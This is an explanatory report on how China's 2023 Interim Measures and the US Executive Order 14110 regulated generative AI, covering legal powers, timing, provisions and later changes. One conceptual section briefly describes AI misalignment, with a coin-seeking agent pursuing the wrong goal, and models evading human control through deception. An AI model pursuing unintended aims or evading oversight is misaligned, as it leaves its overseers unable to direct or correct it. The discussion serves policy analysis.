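# How the United States and China Responded to Generative AI in 2023

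## What was each government regulating, and with what powers?

Generative AI refers to artificial intelligence models that produce text, images, audio, video or other content. In 2023 the governments of China and the United States each made their first rules aimed at it. Seven Chinese government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August and imposed binding duties on companies that offer such services to the public. The White House first collected voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and on 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), a long set of instructions to federal agencies. The Interim Measures remain in force, but President Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

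### The technology and the worries about it

The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT could answer questions, draft essays or write computer code on request. It had no fixed task, unlike many earlier tools for synthetic media, which did one job such as swapping a face in a video. Its developers could not list in advance everything it might write.

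China was partly ready for ChatGPT. On 25 November 2022, five days before its release, Chinese regulators had finalised rules on "deep synthesis", meaning deepfakes and other synthetic media. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of the internet, data and AI, judged those rules insufficient and quickly began working on new ones. The deep synthesis rules relied heavily on labels, which are much less useful for chatbot text than for fake videos. They also covered only services that ran over the internet. Sheehan ranks control over information, and the political stability that the Communist Party expects from it, as the main motive for Chinese AI regulation, ahead of social harms and the ambition to lead the world in AI. Chatbots are an obvious problem for that control because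 they can write fluent answers to any political question.

The American government's concerns were more varied than China's. The opening sections of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) list fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. They single out security risks involving biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

The two legal definitions of generative AI are nearly the same, but the two instruments applied at different stages. Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempts companies and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. EO 14110 had a category for models themselves, the "dual-use foundation model".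 This was a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model could meet that definition before any member of the public had used it, while a Chinese company training the same model in private could stay outside the Interim Measures.

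### How China makes a binding rule

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the country's legal texts, with the constitution at the top. Statutes passed by the national legislature (the National People's Congress) and its Standing Committee come next, followed by administrative regulations from the State Council, which is roughly equivalent to a cabinet, and then departmental rules from individual ministries and agencies. The Interim Measures have the form of departmental rules.

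The Interim Measures are a departmental rule, which under Article 91 may only implement higher law. Without a basis in higher law, such a rule cannot add to the obligations of citizens or organisations, reduce their rights or expand the powers of the department that wrote it. The State Council can change or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate. When a subject falls under several departments, either the State Council legislates or the departments issue a rule together, which helps explain why seven departments issued the Interim Measures jointly.

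These limits also explain why the Interim Measures, though binding on companies, draw much of their force from laws that predate ChatGPT. Article 1 names these laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and Article 21 refers most penalties to them. Where they set no penalty, regulators may issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly or order corrections, and may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

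*Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes the CAC as a merged organ of party and state, officially "a single institution with two nameplates". Under its other nameplate, it is the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace chaired by General Secretary Xi Jinping. The CAC began in 2011 as an office within the propaganda system. The State Council gave it authority over online content in 2014, and later statutes extended its remit to cybersecurity, data and privacy. The Cybersecurity Law also confirmed it as the main regulator of online content, according to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023).

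DigiChina questions whether the CAC's provisions are departmental rules, since the Personal Information Protection Law refers to them separately and the State Council does not count the CAC among its departments. This matters less for the Interim Measures, because six ordinary ministries and agencies issued them alongside the CAC.

Formal limits are a poor guide to how far the CAC will go. On 2 July 2021, it opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, which had raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange two days earlier. The share sale did not appear to meet the legal standard for a review at the time. On 10 July, the CAC published draft rule changes that would require reviews before such foreign listings. It eventually fined DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on national security grounds.

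The Party leadership sits above the CAC. According to Sheehan, the CAC brings a topic to the Party's Central Committee, drafts the rule once the committee approves, and then recruits ministries as co-signatories, which gives them a stake in the rule and adds ways to enforce it. Xi sets the general direction, and in a 2018 speech he called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. But Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules in detail up to mid-2023, and traced many provisions to scholars and think tanks.

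Departmental rules rarely give engineers enough detail to work with. That detail comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. According to SESEC (2024), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, the CAC, the national standards administration and the industry ministry lead the committee. Article 17 of the Interim Measures, for example, requires a security assessment of certain services but doesn't specify what the assessment must cover. In March 2024 TC260 published a technical document, TC260-003, which SESEC says supplies the standard for that assessment. Such documents have no formal rank among legal texts, but a company that wants to pass the assessment has good reason to follow this one.

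The committee's work has since grown. SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports more than 400 published national standards on cybersecurity and data security. It also describes a new working group on AI security with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The group is drafting mandatory standards on AI agents and on human-like chatbots, the latter alongside a CAC regulation.

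### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal agencies. The US Constitution does not mention such orders. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), written for the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if the president draws on a power from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

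The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. President Harry Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production during the Korean War. The Court struck the order down because no statute or constitutional provision authorised it. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion set out what became the standard test for presidential power. Under that test, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against what Congress wants.

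Congress had passed no law regulating generative AI in 2023, so Biden could only tell agencies to use powers they already had. In practice, this is what the phrase "consistent with applicable law" means in EO 14110. The government needed an existing statute that authorized it to place duties on private companies. One such statute was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize defence-related contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Trump had invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat processors open during the pandemic, and Biden used it in EO 14110 to impose reporting duties on AI developers.

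A president also cannot use an executive order to spend more than Congress has appropriated, and a later president can revoke the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order requiring federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

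Both governments extended older laws to a new technology without a new statute from either legislature. The American executive order was much easier to undo, and Donald Trump revoked it after winning the 2024 election. The State Council can annul China's Interim Measures, but China has had no change of ruling party that would give it a reason to.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Comparing the two governments' fears requires a few terms that official texts often don't distinguish. The simplest is misuse, which means that a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as getting help to make a biological weapon. The system may work exactly as its developers intended.

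Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, describes a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin as they intended.

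Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly defines it as losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. In their analysis, this would require a system that can undermine control, a propensity to use its capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

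Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. The agent that ran to the wrong spot was misaligned, but its makers could still switch it off. A person could also cause a loss of control through misuse, by instructing a capable system to escape oversight. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on the subject seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people could lose control through disruption by AI even if no system took over. That definition is too broad for sorting government policy, since almost any serious technological accident would count as a loss of control.

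Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, from misuse or from loss of control. Experts disagree sharply about loss of control. Some cited by Bengio and colleagues consider human extinction plausible, while others think such outcomes are implausible because the capabilities will never arrive or monitoring will catch the danger. A government can therefore take catastrophic risk seriously while considering only misuse by people such as terrorists and hackers. EO 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes both sources of risk, listing help with weapons and cyberattacks as well as the evasion of human control through deception.

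The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so English translations of the same text can differ. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the title of TC260-003 as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, while SESEC's English title has "Security" in place of "Safety". The translators of a later draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), note that it deals mainly with material the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power. This concern is called content security, but English readers may take "AI safety" to mean protection from rogue machines.

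### When a risk counts as a state concern

Officials mention many risks, and a mention costs little. Four grades of evidence, from weakest to strongest, help to judge whether a state treated a particular risk as its own concern:

1. Leaders' speech: a president, minister or Party leader names the risk in public.
2. Non-binding guidance: an official body publishes a framework, principle or voluntary standard that addresses it.
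3. Binding text: a law, rule or order creates a duty that bears on it.
4. Enforcement: officials with staff and money test for it, inspect for it or punish failures to prevent it.

China's voluntary guidance and binding rules can focus on different risks. In September 2025, TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of a non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that the framework warns of loss of human control and of terrorists gaining weapons knowledge, and recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. They write that the main driver of China's binding AI rules, by contrast, has been control of politically sensitive content.

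Part of the gap is procedural. Experts can write a framework quickly, while a departmental rule needs a basis in higher law and often the agreement of several ministries. Guidance may also precede rules. Four months after releasing the framework's first version, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does. The gap between text and enforcement can last longer. Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay detention facility closed in his first week as president, and it was still open fifteen years later.

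A regulation can cover something without naming it. China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms does not contain the term "artificial intelligence", as Sheehan points out, yet it governs many of the AI systems that Chinese people use every day. The Interim Measures never mention loss of control, but that alone is weak evidence that they don't address it. A better test is whether any duty in the text would make a company look for the danger or stop it, whatever the text calls it.

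## Who acted when in 2023, and why in that order?

China placed binding duties on generative AI companies before the United States did. Its Interim Measures took effect eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and about eleven weeks before Biden signed EO 14110.

| Date in 2023 | Government | Step | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | China | Deep synthesis rules take effect | Yes |
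| 26 January | United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) releases its AI Risk Management Framework | No |
| 11 April | China | CAC publishes draft rules on generative AI | Not yet |
| 4 May | United States | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies | No |
| 10 and 13 July | China | Seven government bodies sign, then publish, the Interim Measures | Not yet |
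| 21 July | United States | Seven companies make voluntary commitments | No |
| 15 August | China | Interim Measures take effect | Yes |
| 12 September | United States | Eight more companies make commitments | No |
| 18 October | China | Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | No |
| 30 October | United States | President Biden signs EO 14110 | In part, through reporting duties |
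| November | Both | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | No |
| 15 November | Both | Biden and Xi agree to hold government talks on AI | No |

Chinese rules carry several dates, so accounts often date the same rule differently. The Cyberspace Administration of China approved its *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) at a meeting on 3 November 2022 but did not publish them until 11 December. ChatGPT came out between those dates, so it did not influence the final text.

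The CAC accepted comments on its draft of the Interim Measures until 10 May (Inside Privacy, *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*, 2023). It approved a final version on 23 May, only 13 days later (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The heads of all seven bodies signed it on 10 July, and the Chinese central government published the text on 13 July. In the United States, Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October, and the Federal Register published it on 1 November (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

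### Where China's earlier rules came from

China's first algorithm rules grew out of a dispute over Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao used a recommendation algorithm, software that chooses what to show each user, and by 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. In December 2016, ByteDance's founder Zhang Yiming told a business magazine that Toutiao was not a media company and did not need an editor-in-chief (Sheehan, 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an era of algorithms.

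The newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017. The following April, the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The app had real problems, including deceptive medical advertisements, but Sheehan thinks the Party mainly objected to losing control over which stories people saw. Toutiao used software to make that choice, which had always been made by editors whom the Party could hold responsible.

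Worries about deepfakes came a little later. In February 2019 an internet user known as Face Change Bro put one actress's face on another's in a clip from a 1994 television series, and the video went viral. Two months later, a subcommittee of the national legislature announced amendments to the civil code that would ban using technology to fabricate someone's likeness. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. By November the CAC had issued rules requiring labels on fabricated audio and video, and in December it told platforms to use their recommendation systems to promote approved content.

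Both sets of rules were vague, and the CAC wanted better ones. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee gave it the backing it needed by including recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a five-year plan for legal work. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021 and on deep synthesis in January 2022.

The rules also came to reflect other people's concerns. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights to meet them. The article angered the public, and the rules on recommendation algorithms later included a duty to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason for this duty.

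Companies had influence too. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, argued that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted the new term and a much wider definition. Sheehan suggests that Tencent may have brought more regulation on itself, though the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway.

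Because of this wide definition, China had already signed a rule that covered chatbots when ChatGPT appeared, even though the rule was written mainly with fake videos in mind. Article 23 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) includes technology for generating text and for question-and-answer dialogue. Article 17 requires chat and writing services that imitate a person to carry a conspicuous label if they might mislead the public.

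### The algorithm registry is older than ChatGPT

China's algorithm registry comes from its rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, more than 17 months before the Interim Measures on generative AI. The CAC made the first filings public in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They covered products as different as search-engine filters and apps that recommended parenting tips.

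Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules then extended the registry by requiring filings from providers whose deep synthesis services could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and from the companies that gave them technical support. The Interim Measures added no new registry and required generative AI providers to meet the existing filing duties. But regulators began to use the system differently in 2023, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them.

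The idea of an algorithm registry may have come partly from the United States. While the CAC was consulting experts on the recommendation rules, one of them pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms. Public entries in both systems briefly describe what each algorithm does and sometimes its data, but New York's directory covers algorithms that public agencies use, while China's registry covers those of private companies. China also had precedents of its own. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after a scandal over medical advertising on the search engine Baidu, and the CAC had run a registry for blockchains since 2019. The New York example was probably not essential, because China has long registered many things, from building projects to the colour of cars.

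### Why China's binding rules came first

By the spring of 2023 the CAC had two regulations to copy from, a working registry, and some experience with AI companies. In an earlier meeting about ByteDance's algorithms, officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff had to explain it with metaphors. Sheehan describes the registry as regulatory "scaffolding" that makes each later rule easier to build. The April draft used it this way, directing generative AI providers to the existing registry.

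The dates support this explanation. Nearly four years passed between the attacks on Toutiao in the *People's Daily* and the draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and nearly three between the face-swap video and the draft on deep synthesis. After ChatGPT's release, the CAC produced a draft in less than five months. The time from draft to signature shrank less. It was about four months for the recommendation rules, ten for the deep synthesis rules and three for the Interim Measures. China therefore saved most of its time before the drafts were finished, when earlier work would help most.

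Reuse can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2019 the CAC responded to the Zao app within about three months, without a registry to build on. It can act quickly when a product attracts enough attention, and in 2023 it had a Chinese product to worry about as well as an American one. Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users about a month before the draft, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025).

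The White House also started with existing measures, which were mostly advisory. It had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and NIST (2023) released its voluntary framework for managing AI risks the following January. The law firm Orrick's *NIST releases new AI framework to help organizations mitigate risk* (2023) explains that Congress had asked for the framework in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. The framework was therefore not a response to ChatGPT, although it appeared eight weeks after ChatGPT's release.

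On 4 May, Harris and other officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. The White House (2023) reported that officials asked the companies to act in line with both the blueprint and the NIST framework. Eleven weeks later, seven companies promised measures such as testing their systems before release. Biden said at that event that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). When eight more companies joined in September, the White House called the promises a "bridge to government action" (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

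The lack of an AI statute only partly explains why the American government sought voluntary commitments from companies before issuing an order. Biden could have invoked the Defense Production Act in May, as he later did in EO 14110. A long order to many agencies probably took more time to write than a set of promises. The White House was already working on the order in July, when it announced the first commitments.

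### Were the two governments answering each other?

ChatGPT set off both the Chinese and American responses. There is much less evidence that either government wrote its rules in reply to the other's.

The CAC had approved the text of the Interim Measures in May, and the White House had been meeting the companies since that month, so the release of the American commitments in July, eight days after China published the Measures, does not show that one prompted the other. Sheehan traces the Chinese draft to the leap in performance that ChatGPT demonstrated. Ye (2023), in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*, a Reuters report from the day the draft was released, also places it in the generative AI boom. Harris (2023) began *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* with the opportunities and risks of generative AI.

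Some American politicians used China's rules as an argument for regulation. When Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced his plans to regulate AI in 2023, he called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival write the rules. But Schumer did not speak for the White House, whose public accounts of the May meeting and of both rounds of commitments do not mention Chinese regulation. Governments seldom credit their rivals, so this omission is only weak evidence that Biden was not responding to the CAC.

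American influence on China is easier to find, and it came mainly through competition. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) describes ChatGPT and the October 2022 American export controls on semiconductors as two earthquakes that began a new era of rivalry. The controls restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train large models. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they looked like a possibly existential threat to Chinese AI at the time, although stockpiles and new chips from Nvidia later reduced their effect. Meanwhile, ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and China's economy had grown by only 3.1 percent in 2022.

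The Carnegie Endowment argues that these pressures made China's leaders willing to give up some control to catch up, and that this helps explain why the final Measures were milder than the April draft. Chinese scholars were also publicly asking for a milder text, and Baidu and other companies were lobbying for one, so it is hard to tell how much the chip controls contributed. This is still the best evidence that an American policy affected the Interim Measures, although the chip controls had nothing to do with regulating chatbots.

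China's experts studied foreign rules, as the New York example shows. Almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. For AI regulation as a whole, Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act, but it was moving too slowly, so they had to go ahead without it. Sheehan concludes from his conversations with these analysts that leading the world in AI governance was a "nice-to-have" for China and that this goal had little influence on its rules.

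Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative comes closer to a reply. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), it opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The ministry did not name the United States, but the chip controls are an obvious target. The Biden administration had also consulted 20 governments about the voluntary commitments, and China is not on the list in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). But Xi was complaining about access to technology and a say in international rules, and he did so two months after China's own rules had taken effect.

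There is also no sign that the two governments coordinated. Chinese representatives attended the Bletchley summit in November, and Biden and Xi agreed on 15 November to set up government talks on AI (Xinhua, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI*, 2023). By then the Interim Measures had been in force for three months, and Biden had signed his order two weeks earlier.

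## What do China's generative AI measures require?

The Interim Measures have only 24 articles, and most of their duties fall on "providers". Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer services, including by offering a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build the model into their own products. A company can therefore be a provider without running its own chatbot.

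### Content and training data

Article 4 requires services to uphold the "core socialist values" and bars them from producing material that Chinese law already prohibits. This includes incitement to subvert the state or divide the country, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, false and harmful information, and content that damages the nation's image. The rules apply to users as well as the company that offers the service.

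Chinese censors had long blocked websites and searched for forbidden words. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum on the April 2023 draft of the Measures, the analyst Paul Triolo argued that these methods would not work for a chatbot, which writes a new answer each time. He said companies would have to build the political limits into the model by choosing its training data and having people rate its answers, so that further training favours the acceptable ones. He called this the "political alignment problem".

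Article 4 also requires effective measures against discrimination based on traits such as ethnicity, faith, sex, age or health, from designing the algorithm to running the service. The accuracy requirement is looser. Providers must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. A provider that has made a real effort does not break this rule if its chatbot sometimes gets a date wrong.

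Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, pointed out that developers copy much of their data from the web and that its copyright status is unclear. The Supreme People's Court left that question to later cases when it issued guidance on AI disputes in September 2026. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that the court found too much disagreement over the unauthorised use of copyrighted works for training.

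The measures impose two different duties that are both called labelling. Article 8 requires providers to give clear rules and training to the people who tag examples for a model to learn from, and to check samples of their work. Article 12 covers the labels that users see on generated images and video, and refers to the deep synthesis rules for details.

### Responsibility for output

Under Article 9, a provider bears the responsibility of a producer of online content, so it cannot treat a chatbot's answer as something a user posted. Toner thought a similar article in the draft went too far, because it made a company that offered a model through an API responsible even for problems caused by the design of a client's app. The final article adds that providers bear this responsibility "in accordance with law", which makes it vaguer, but companies that offer APIs still count as providers.

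Chinese courts have not read this responsibility as a duty to pay for every wrong answer. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions. The chatbot gave a wrong campus address, repeated the error, and generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the answer proved false. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the case in January 2026, according to the lawyer Ivy Liang. Under later guidance from the Supreme People's Court, a person harmed by an AI system usually has to show that the company was at fault. Zhao reports that the court did not want excessive liability to discourage innovation.

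Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report the matter to the authorities. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off users it discovers using the service for illegal activities, keep the records, and report the matter. The article does not itself require providers to search for illegal content or activities, although Article 15 requires them to give the public an easy way to complain.

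Other duties protect users. Providers must state whom a service is for and take steps to keep minors from becoming addicted to it (Article 10). They may not collect unnecessary personal information, or unlawfully keep or share what users type (Article 11).

### Inspections, foreign services and penalties

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Article 19 also lets regulators inspect a service after launch. On request, a provider must explain the source, size and type of its training data, its tagging rules and how its algorithms work, and must give inspectors technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

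Under Article 20, if a service provided from outside mainland China breaks Chinese law, the CAC is to have other bodies take "technical measures" against it. *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023) interprets this as blocking the service. It adds that a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into a product for the public must itself comply with the Measures and can face penalties if it does not.

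Article 21 leaves most penalties to older laws, so the possible fines change when those laws do. The national legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A chatbot company that failed to remove prohibited content would probably fall under the new Article 69, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025). Fines start at 50,000 yuan and reach 2 million if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. If the consequences are particularly severe, the maximum is 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. Regulators can also close the app or revoke the company's licence, which would hurt a large company far more than a fine.

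### What changed between April and July

The CAC's April draft was stricter than the final text in many places. The table compares the two, using the translation of the draft by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

| Subject | April draft | Final Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public only (Art. 2) |
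| Output | Must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Effective measures to improve them (Art. 7) |
| Retraining after bad output | Within three months (Art. 15) | No deadline (Art. 14) |
| Reporting illegal content or use | No duty | Duty to report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
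| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | Service agreement with registered users (Art. 9) |
| Profiling of users | Banned (Art. 11) | No specific ban (Art. 11) |
| Over-reliance and addiction | Protection for all users (Art. 10) | Protection for minors (Art. 10) |
| Security assessment | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
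| Foreign services | No article | Technical measures against those that break the law (Art. 20) |
| Fines where other laws set none | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |
| Promoting development | One general article (Art. 3) | Several articles (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |

The changes on accuracy matter most for companies. The draft required them to achieve accuracy, while the final text requires them only to work toward it. The draft also banned all "false information" and anything that might upset the economic or social order. The final text bans false and harmful information and does not mention the economic order.

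The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. The draft's Chinese wording can also mean that the rules cover people who develop or use generative AI *in order to* serve the public. Toner noticed at the time that every later article in the draft applied only to providers, which would seem to exclude researchers. The final text at least removed the ambiguity.

Some changes made the rules stricter. The final text added duties to report illegal content and illegal use, an article on foreign services, and a ban on harming the nation's image. Article 14 contains the duty to stop generating illegal content, although Duan and colleagues write that the final text deleted it. They also warn that dropping the identity check from the Measures may change little, since other internet rules can still require one. An article in Asia Times cautioned against taking the milder text as a sign that China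 was relaxing its oversight of AI.

The articles on development are mostly statements of policy. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation, graded by type of service. Article 5 encourages the use of generative AI in every industry. Article 6 supports Chinese work on algorithms and chips, shared computing power, and public platforms for training data. None sets a budget or deadline, or entitles companies to anything.

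### Why did the CAC soften its draft?

The Measures are among the most heavily amended rules in the CAC's history, according to *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Observers have attributed the changes to pressure from experts and companies, a weak economy, and draft requirements that were technically impossible to meet.

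There is good evidence that outside pressure, at least from scholars, influenced the final measures. The Carnegie Endowment describes the scholars' pushback as unprecedented. They held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, many of which were adopted in the final text. Baidu lobbied in private, so its effect is harder to trace. The CAC may also have expected to make concessions. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the April draft as a makeshift effort to assert control and show companies how existing law applied. That would help explain how the CAC could approve a much-changed text so soon after comments closed.

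The list of signatories supports the economic explanation. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, signed the final Measures second, ahead of five other bodies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* says the science ministry, another new signatory, could counterbalance the CAC's focus on security. The final text also cites the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis, which the draft did not.

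The economic figures are weaker evidence. The Carnegie Endowment mentions youth unemployment of 21.3 percent in June 2023, but the CAC had approved the Measures on 23 May, so that figure could only have influenced changes made while the other bodies were giving their consent. China's slow growth in 2022 and the American chip controls came early enough to influence the Measures.

The changes in wording fit the technical explanation. Language models learn without any indication of which statements are true. Kimball Chen made this point about the draft in the DigiChina forum and added that even "accurate" was unclear, since an incomplete answer can mislead as badly as a false one. Toner expected the rule on training data to leave Chinese developers short of data, because they needed enormous amounts of text and could not vouch for all of it. Meeting the three-month deadline would have been possible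 but expensive. The China Project notes that companies would have had to retrain models, including old ones, outside their normal schedule, and that developers of open-source models would have struggled most.

But technical limits do not explain why the CAC added articles promoting the industry or dropped the fine, which at a maximum of about $14,000 was trivial for a company like Baidu. Economic worries explain those changes better. The explanations are compatible, since experts and companies could tell the CAC which demands nobody could meet, and economic worries gave officials a reason to listen. The CAC kept its political content rules almost unchanged, which suggests that it gave way mainly on points it cared less about.

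### What the exemption leaves unregulated

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures do not apply to a company that trains a model and lets only its own engineers use it, even if the model is the most capable in China. The company has no duty under them to check where its training data came from, to assess or file the model, to answer inspectors' questions about it, or to report and correct harmful output. The Measures set no threshold for a model's size, the computing power behind it or its abilities, so none of these affects whether they apply.

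Other laws still apply to this company, including those on data, privacy, cybersecurity and crime. The exemption ends if the company offers the model to the public. Article 7 covers the earliest stage of training, so the company would then be responsible for data it had collected before the Measures applied to it.

The Measures never define "the public". Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers who wrote about the draft in the DigiChina forum, could not tell whether the term included business customers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* notes that China's earlier rules on algorithms and deep synthesis applied to services for both individuals and businesses. MERICS reads the exemption in the final version broadly, giving medical diagnosis and factory automation as examples of exempt uses. A model that reaches consumers through another company's app is a harder case,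 but it is probably covered because the definition of a provider includes those offering services through APIs.

These commentators explain the exemption mainly as industrial policy. China's leaders wanted generative AI in factories, laboratories and courts, and The China Project argues that regulating in-house tools the same way as public chatbots would only have slowed adoption. None of the commentators suggests that officials had examined powerful private models and found them safe.

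A newer rule may have narrowed the gap by covering private models, since its duties do not depend on offering a service to the public. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that trial measures on AI ethics review took effect in March 2026 and require organisations to set up internal ethics committees. Some high-risk work, including highly autonomous AI for safety-critical settings, may also need review by outside experts. For most projects, though, the company's own committee does the review.

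### The Measures in 2026

China has changed related laws but has not replaced the Interim Measures, and companies still file new services under them. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts 48 such services in January and February 2026.

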